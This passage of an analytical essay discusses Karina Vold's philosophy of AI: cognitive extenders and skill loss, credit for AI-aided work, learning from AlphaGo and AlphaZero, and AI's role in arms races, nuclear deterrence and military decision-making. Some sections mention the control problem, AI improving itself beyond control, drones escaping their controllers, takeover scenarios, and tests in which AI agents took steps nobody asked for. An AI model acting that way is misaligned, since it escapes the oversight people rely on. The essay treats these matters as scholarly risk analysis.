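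Part of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not those in the AI group who had copied GPT-5's answers. The second experiment, with 667 people, used a pretest to exclude people instead, and the gap was smaller, with scores of 71% and 77%. A third experiment tested reading comprehension in 201 people, and the scores were 76% and 89%.

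The pretest in the second experiment also makes it possible to look for people like Ben. In the AI group, 61% said they had used GPT-5 mainly to get answers. On average, these people finished 11 points below their own pretest scores, while the control group finished one point above. Their pretest scores had been similar to everyone else's, but they had chosen how to use the AI, so some other difference could explain the result. People are also unlikely to have forgotten how fractions work in 15 minutes. The AI group skipped more problems in the first and third experiments, and nobody's pay depended on getting answers right, so some of the decline was probably due to reduced effort. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts.

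*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports that in a larger experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students, unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but these students did 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a tutor with built-in scaffolding largely avoided this harm, so the harm depends on how the tool helps. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign of harm in another randomised experiment once the AI was removed, and less-educated participants who had used it did slightly better than those who hadn't.

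The real case closest to Ben's comes from medicine, because the doctors involved already had the skill. After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopy, the rate at which experienced doctors found precancerous growths when working without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, the study covered only 19 doctors, and their patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. There is good evidence that AI can deprive people of practice, at least in the short run, but much weaker evidence that it destroys skills they already have.

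### Extenders in mental health

In their 2022 chapter *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo apply the idea to people who may need such tools most. They imagine Helen, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, whose glasses label objects, recognise her family and guide her outside the house. Her ten-year-old grandson Lewis, who has ADHD, has a device that monitors his movements, speech and gaze and uses a scored game to help him focus. He is allowed to keep it during exams.

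The chapter also changes the argument for calling such tools part of the mind. The parity argument requires a tool to do what a brain could do, but much of the appeal of AI is that it does things no brain can. Vold and Hernández-Orallo therefore rely on complementarity, the idea that different inner and outer parts can form one mind if they are well enough integrated. They measure integration by degree along several dimensions, such as trust, reliability and how far the tool is tailored to its user. Complementarity is more plausible for AI than parity, but they don't specify how much integration is enough, and the members of a good team also complement one another without usually being considered one mind.

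Besides Alzheimer's, learning disabilities and addiction, Vold and Hernández-Orallo discuss borderline personality disorder and autism, which Vold had not covered in 2018. A. Bray suggests that people with borderline personality disorder use those close to them to regulate their emotions, so losing a partner would be like losing part of their brain. Vold and Hernández-Orallo think an AI extender could be more dependable than a partner, though a company can also withdraw a product. For autistic people, an extender could make tone of voice and body language explicit. It could also suggest less noticeable repetitive movements for managing sensory overload.

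To see where else extenders might help, they searched the World Health Organization's descriptions of mental disorders for words connected with each of the 14 abilities, and checked the matches by hand. Researchers can use the matches to decide where to look, but they are not evidence that a device would work.

Their boldest claim is that a reliable, well-integrated extender can be a genuine cure. Yet they say that a device that cures a phobia is not an extender, because its effect lasts after the patient stops using it. The two claims use "cure" in different senses. They compare Lewis's device to glasses, but people don't usually say that glasses cure short sight.

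In the chapter, Vold and Hernández-Orallo list five risks. A device might steer patients without giving them reasons, or fail when they depend on it. Healthy people might experiment with extenders that nobody has tested properly. Access to an extender's data would be like reading its user's mind, and exam boards or airport security might take the device away. Vold and Hernández-Orallo want rules at least as strict as those for drugs, and informed consent before a manufacturer updates a device, discontinues it or looks at its data. They also suggest removing a device temporarily, at planned times, so that patients learn what they can do without it.

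### Credit and responsibility

If extenders are part of the mind, people should get credit for what they achieve with them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, Nyholm tests this claim on the DeepMind employee who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board against Lee Sedol. Nyholm supposes that this man barely knew the game and, in one version, that he heard the moves through a hidden earbud. The man would look like the best player in the world. His skill would vanish without AlphaGo, so the removal test in the definition of an extender does not rule out his case.

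Nyholm reads Vold as holding that the more independently a system works, the less sense it makes to treat it as part of someone's mind, and reports that Chalmers has expressed the same doubt about ChatGPT. On this view, AlphaGo has not extended the mind of the man using it. It has only enabled him to act as if he were more intelligent, which Nyholm calls "artificial" enhancement. He thinks real enhancement requires the tool to be part of the person's mind and the person to deserve credit for the result, and that deserving credit usually takes effort, talent or sacrifice.

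This deals with tools that do nearly all of a task, which Dana's diagram could not. But effort is a poor guide to ability. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. A smartwatch starts warning him of anxiety attacks and suggesting ways to calm down. Staying calm now takes him less effort, so he may deserve less praise each time he manages it, but he is clearly better at it.

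Telakivi and colleagues ask if an extender can affect whether people are responsible at all, and not only how much praise they deserve. In their view, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about moral reasons, and act on the result. In each of their three imagined cases, a device supplies a missing ability. A shirt improves Mari's control of her impulses, a helmet tells Riku what other people are feeling, and a pump gives Lisa, who is depressed, the motivation to act. The pump works partly by injecting chemicals, so it is closer to the drugs that Hernández-Orallo and Vold exclude.

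In three other cases, the device takes an ability away. Reko's planning assistant ends up making his decisions, Jari's memory enhancer gives him false memories, and Sari's moral adviser leaves her with no motivation of her own. Telakivi and colleagues find it natural to count the device as part of the agent when it helps, but as an obstacle to the agent when it harms. They defend this difference by distinguishing what makes up a cognitive system from what makes up an agent, and would decide responsibility case by case.

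People risk counting a device as part of someone only when they like the results. Jari's case doesn't require that selectiveness. People sometimes have false memories without any device, and others often excuse them for acting on those memories without denying that the memories are theirs.

### AI agents

Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the tool's lack of autonomy "crucial" to the difference between extension and collaboration. AI agents in 2026 choose their own steps through long tasks, and the AISI tests showed that they can take steps nobody asked for. A programmer who describes a feature to an agent and comes back when it is finished has delegated the work, as she might to a contractor, rather than extended her mind. The same model might be an extender if it completes her lines of code as she types and she shapes her thinking around its suggestions.

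The framework classifies uses of AI rather than models. It still fits some uses of current AI, but the most advanced uses increasingly fall outside it. In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo still works with the extended mind thesis but proposes assessing both people and machines by what they contribute to the teams they will work in, which is closer to A + E.

Many of the ethical problems remain after this change. The programmer can lose her skills through delegation as easily as through extension, and she can be just as helpless when the agent is unavailable. But she can no longer claim all the credit for the work, as an extender's user can, or argue that interfering with the tool is interfering with her mind.

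### Learning from machines

A person who has internalised a tool's method need not fear losing the tool. Vold's AI2050 project studies this kind of learning and, according to Schmidt Sciences, looks for ways of learning from AI that suit human abilities and limits. Her main example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the program's unforeseen winning moves. As she explains in U of T Magazine's *AI Learns Everything It Knows from Humans*, Go players learn from proverbs such as "line two is the route to defeat", which help them but also make them less flexible. Since the match, players have studied AlphaGo's moves and tried to work out new proverbs.

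Vold calls this kind of help "scaffolding". It is temporary when people can learn the machine's strategy and then work without the machine. It may be permanent when brains and machines work too differently, as she thinks they do in reading medical images. She also argues that people can sometimes learn from a black box, as Go players learn from AlphaGo's moves without knowing why it chose them. She is still working out when this is enough. Go is a favourable case because players soon find out whether a new idea wins games, whereas a doctor who copies a machine's diagnoses may wait years to learn which were right.

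In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people chess ideas that only AlphaZero used. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones it had considered. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They called each remaining pattern a "concept" and illustrated it with chess positions.

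The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
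| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the group was tiny and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The study also had no comparison group that studied other positions from AlphaZero's games, which would have helped test that explanation.

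The experiment only partly supports Vold's view of black boxes. The grandmasters seem to have learned something without being given explanations, or even names for the concepts. But the researchers had to look inside AlphaZero to choose the examples.

Vold's larger worry is about machines that discover things. In 2023 she told Schmidt Sciences that as AI gets better than people at developing theories and proving theorems, "we risk losing access to this advanced knowledge", and she warned of AI "replacing us as thinkers". A proof from November 2026 shows that losing access to knowledge and being replaced as thinkers are separate dangers. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2008, implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture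 (2008-2019)*, Aaronson (2019) announced a proof by two other mathematicians, which did not settle the matter, and recalled getting the mathematician Terence Tao to spend an hour or two on the conjecture.

The startup Physical Superintelligence then proved the conjecture with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it, and that the proof-checking program Lean had certified it.

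People therefore did not lose access to this knowledge, and experts can now use its methods themselves. But a machine took the step that people had failed to take for 18 years, so the case does not lessen Vold's fear of replacement. Access also depends on experts having the time and training to read what the machines produce.

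## AI and war: arms races, weapons and decisions to use force

Vold and Harris examine three routes to catastrophe in their chapter: the control problem, a race to build AI, and the use of AI as a weapon. They spend less time on the last two because other technologies, above all nuclear weapons, pose similar dangers. But these two routes depend on fewer assumptions about future machines, and Vold has since written about AI in war.

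### Racing to build AI

Following Bostrom, Vold and Harris give two reasons why a close race is bad for safety. First, it discourages pausing. Some safety measures may depend on the details of a system, so nobody can develop them until the system is nearly finished. If this work takes three months, a team that is a year ahead can stop to do it and stay in front, but a team that is a month ahead would lose its lead to a rival that skips the work. Second, a safety measure may make a system slower or less capable, so a team with a narrow lead risks losing it by adopting the measure.

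The measures that teams skip might include those that would stop an AI from improving itself beyond anyone's control. A race would then increase the risk of extinction by making the control problem more likely.

An uncontrollable AI would harm its makers too, so a team has reason to cut corners only if it thinks losing the race is worse than the added danger. Competitors could also agree on safety standards, and then no team would lose its lead by pausing. But in a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which Vold and Harris cite, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's progress. Rivals would probably need this information to check that everyone was keeping an agreement, but without an agreement it could make the race more dangerous.

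Some evidence suggests that competition loosens the limits companies set for themselves. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe how OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses of its models in January 2024, though it kept the ban on weapons. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons, citing a "global competition" for leadership in AI. These changes concern what companies let people do with AI, so they don't show that anyone skipped safety work. Defence contracts are also profitable, so companies would have a reason to change the rules even without a race.

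Talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody is racing. Vold and Harris cite Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argue that military language encourages competitors to see each other as enemies. A government that expects a rival to become dominant through AI has a motive to attack before that happens. The government could be wrong about its rival, and such a war need not involve any AI. Erskine and Miller add that AI companies have commercial reasons to encourage talk of a race. OpenAI, for example, has said the race is "effectively over" if American companies can't train on copyrighted works while Chinese developers can.

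### Hidden submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side expecting an attack to bring retaliation, so each needs weapons that would survive a first strike. Submarines serve this purpose because they are hard to find. Vold and Harris describe how AI could combine surveillance data with underwater drones to track submarines closely enough for an enemy to destroy them all at once.

A deliberate first strike would require nearly perfect tracking of the enemy's missile submarines. Suppose a country has four at sea and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently. The enemy's chance of finding all four is about 66%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one survives to retaliate. Few governments would take that risk. But the country that owns the submarines may see a 66% chance of losing its deterrent, and in a crisis it might fire first. It might do the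 same if it only believed that the enemy's AI was this good, which is why Vold and Harris think a mistaken belief about a rival's AI can be destabilising in itself.

Erskine and Miller think AI is unlikely to make nuclear forces vulnerable enough to invite a disarming strike in the foreseeable future, but they share the concern about uncertainty. They add that AI could expose mobile missile launchers and help attackers disrupt the systems that control a nuclear arsenal. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine reports Benjamin Zala's suggestion that pattern recognition could instead make a state more confident that its own forces would survive.

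In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control. This rules out a launch ordered by a machine, but a president who believed a machine's false warning could still order one. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which may each build their own AI systems. A president could face conflicting AI assessments during a crisis.

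### Misuse and autonomous weapons

Most misuse of AI, such as automated hacking, disinformation or drone attacks, would have to do far more damage than usual to threaten humanity's existence. Vold and Harris imagine someone telling an AI to suck the oxygen out of the air, launch a country's whole nuclear arsenal or invent a deadly airborne virus. They also warn that automated systems connected to nuclear missiles would attract attackers, and that a malfunction in one could be severe.

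Lethal autonomous weapons can find, select and attack targets without human intervention. Critics worry that they violate human dignity, that they can't reliably spare civilians, and that nobody may be responsible for what they do. Vold and Harris take these objections seriously but ask whether such weapons could lead to human extinction. The weapons might contribute by making it easier to go to war, so that more disputes become wars. Extinction would require further steps, such as failing states and mass murder.

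The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton described another possibility, in which killer drones somehow learn to operate without their controllers. Vold and Harris conclude that this scenario adds no distinct risk, however it comes about. If someone hacks the drones, it is misuse, and if the drones malfunction, start improving themselves and develop harmful goals, it is the control problem again. But a weapon can make a familiar danger much more likely without creating a new one, so their conclusion is little help in judging how much autonomous weapons add to the total risk.

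### Does "indirect" mean less serious?

Vold and Harris call all these risks indirect, but they use the word in two ways. They first count a risk as direct if the catastrophe itself can reach everyone. Later, they call the risk from misuse indirect because AI is "just one link in the causal chain". An airborne virus that killed everybody would be a direct risk in the first sense, even if AI had only helped someone design it.

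Neither sense of the word implies anything about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war this century is 10% without AI and 12% with it. The extra two percentage points could matter more than a one-in-a-thousand direct risk from AI, even allowing that most nuclear wars would probably not end in extinction.

In a 2022 paper on current and near-term AI, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can be an existential "risk factor", meaning that it raises the probability of other disasters, such as nuclear war, even if it doesn't cause one by itself. They describe how AI might do this without escaping control, by shifting power between states, companies and citizens, and by damaging the information that societies rely on to respond to threats.

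Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine with an "accumulative" path, in which smaller harms, including manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, gradually build up. These harms weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Both accounts fit poorly with Vold and Harris's requirement that AI play a *sine qua non* role. In the nuclear example, one war in six would not have happened without AI, but nobody could tell whether a given war was that one. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society might still have collapsed if any one of the harms had been absent, so no single use of AI was necessary. The requirement does keep the subject manageable, since without it almost any technology or bad government could count as a risk factor. But it would be better to limit the category by how much AI raises the probability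 of catastrophe.

Indirect risks give people more places to intervene, which is a reason to treat them differently but not to take them less seriously. A government could slow an AI race, hide its submarines better, or build up food reserves for the aftermath of a nuclear war.

### Helping leaders decide

In her 2024 article *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming*, Vold examines whether AI could help leaders decide if they should go to war. She argues that it could improve their memory, planning and understanding of other people's minds, which would give a strategic advantage to those who used it successfully. She also warns that they could come to rely on it too much.

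Help with understanding an adversary's mind is perhaps the most valuable of these aids. Erskine reports a related argument by Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who use the Cuban Missile Crisis to suggest that AI could help leaders recognise when an opponent is acting out of fear. But if the opponent also relies on AI, part of what looks like human intention will come from a machine. The promise of a strategic advantage is also hard to reconcile with Vold's earlier chapter. If AI makes one country's leaders better at planning, its rivals have a reason to adopt similar systems before they know how these can fail.

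In Erskine's report, Vold recommends regulating and monitoring both autonomous weapons and systems that support human decisions. Her reasons are largely those she gave for regulating AI extenders. Leaders could come to depend on a system that may change or fail, and the system could be used for surveillance or manipulation.

Vold's second article, *Augmenting military decision making with artificial intelligence* (2025), appeared in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, in the special issue that Erskine and Miller introduce. It focuses on the senior commanders who advise political leaders. Vold starts from a study of 30 interviews with current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, which found that they make key planning decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Of these three, she considers only intuition, the ability of experts to see quickly what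 matters in a complex situation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman would check intuitions with structured procedures or algorithms because intuitions are prone to bias, but Vold would rather use AI to improve the intuitions themselves.

The interviews are good evidence that commanders use intuition, but they don't show that it leads to good decisions. Vold says that intuition develops within a particular field, through deliberate practice in a setting where it is safe to fail. But decisions to start a war are rare, and failure is catastrophic. An article in the US Army War College's War Room argues that military research should assume human intuition has "no inherent advantage over AI". Vold makes a stronger case that commanders can't avoid using intuition than that they should trust it.

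She proposes three kinds of help:

- **Ranking courses of action.** A system would compare possible plans using data on terrain, weather, both sides' forces and the civilians in the area. A US Army handbook says that when time is extremely short, a commander can have staff develop a single plan, often chosen by intuition. Vold thinks AI could help narrow the choice.
- **Visualisation.** A system trained on military doctrine and past battles would help commanders picture how events might unfold, perhaps with diagrams.
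- **Monitoring fatigue.** Wearable devices would warn commanders when they were too stressed or tired to think clearly. On 12 September 2001, the advisers in the White House Situation Room had visibly not slept enough.

The ranking system is the most likely to take over the commander's decision. If there is time to develop only one plan and the commander takes the top-ranked one, the system has in effect chosen it, even though Vold describes its output as another piece of evidence for the commander. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, discusses an experimental system called COA-GPT and notes that AI can generate several courses of action. That might give the commander more options, but they would also take more work to check.

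Vold suggests that a system used for visualisation could learn patterns of enemy deception from past battles, but a competent enemy will try to avoid familiar patterns. She does caution that these models produce plausible continuations of past data and can't foresee the future.

The fatigue monitor is more modest and easier to justify, because it doesn't assess the war itself. It does collect intimate data, so Vold wants its use to be voluntary and the data to be accessible only to the user. Adversaries would also want to know when a commander was exhausted.

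Much of this concerns how to fight a war rather than whether to start one. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also emphasises operational command, where officers must combine a lot of information quickly. Vold answers that leaders deciding whether to use force need commanders to tell them what is possible. They do need that advice, but they can't learn from a ranking of plans whether the war would be justified.

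### Automation bias and failing oversight

Vold sets out only the possible benefits of these systems, without endorsing their use. She leaves readers to weigh the benefits against the risks, and says that someone could accept all the benefits and still oppose deployment. But the benefits and risks are hard to weigh separately, because both come from handing work to the system. A commander saves time only by not redoing that work, and commanders develop intuition by doing it.

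One risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without applying one's own judgement. Another is cognitive atrophy, and Vold explains how it makes automation bias more dangerous. A commander needs an independent sense of what a good plan looks like to notice that a system has ranked a bad plan first. That sense weakens as the system does more of the planning, so the commander becomes less able to detect the system's mistakes or take over when it fails. A system that is usually right makes this worse, because people have little reason to stay alert.

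Officers who train with the system from the start may never acquire the skill needed to check it. Each new generation of officers would then have less real control over the system, even though the formal rules still required a human in control. Vold's argument does not depend on AI destroying existing skills, for which the evidence is still weak, as the experiments on atrophy showed.

Officers might keep trusting AI even as they become less able to supervise it. Erskine reports a survey by Paul Lushenko of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers generally trusted AI, and their trust depended partly on human oversight. If they see that a person is in charge, they may not ask whether that person can still recognise a mistake. According to the foreword to *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US defence publication, the central challenge is deciding when commanders should trust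 conclusions reached with a machine's help.

Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo proposes remedies in the same special issue. As Erskine and Miller explain, he worries that groupthink, in which members stop questioning a shared view, can compound automation bias and the loss of skill within organisations. Heng wants governments to teach decision-makers how AI systems work and where they fail. He also wants independent "red teams", supported by senior leaders, to challenge the systems' recommendations. These teams should be close enough to the decision to influence it, but not so close that they adopt the views they are supposed to test.

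Training alone may not be enough, since Heng admits that it could make analysts overconfident. Leaders who want a war could also use a challenge from a red team, or a second AI system, to justify it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans offered an alternative to the CIA's intelligence. Its head defended this as healthy criticism, but Senator Carl Levin accused the office of producing intelligence to support a policy the government already preferred.

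A red team also needs people who can still plan without AI. Vold and Hernández-Orallo suggest that patients remove a device at planned times, and the same approach would suit commanders. Regular exercises without AI would give officers practice and reveal how much skill they had lost, but would use up some of the time the system was meant to save.
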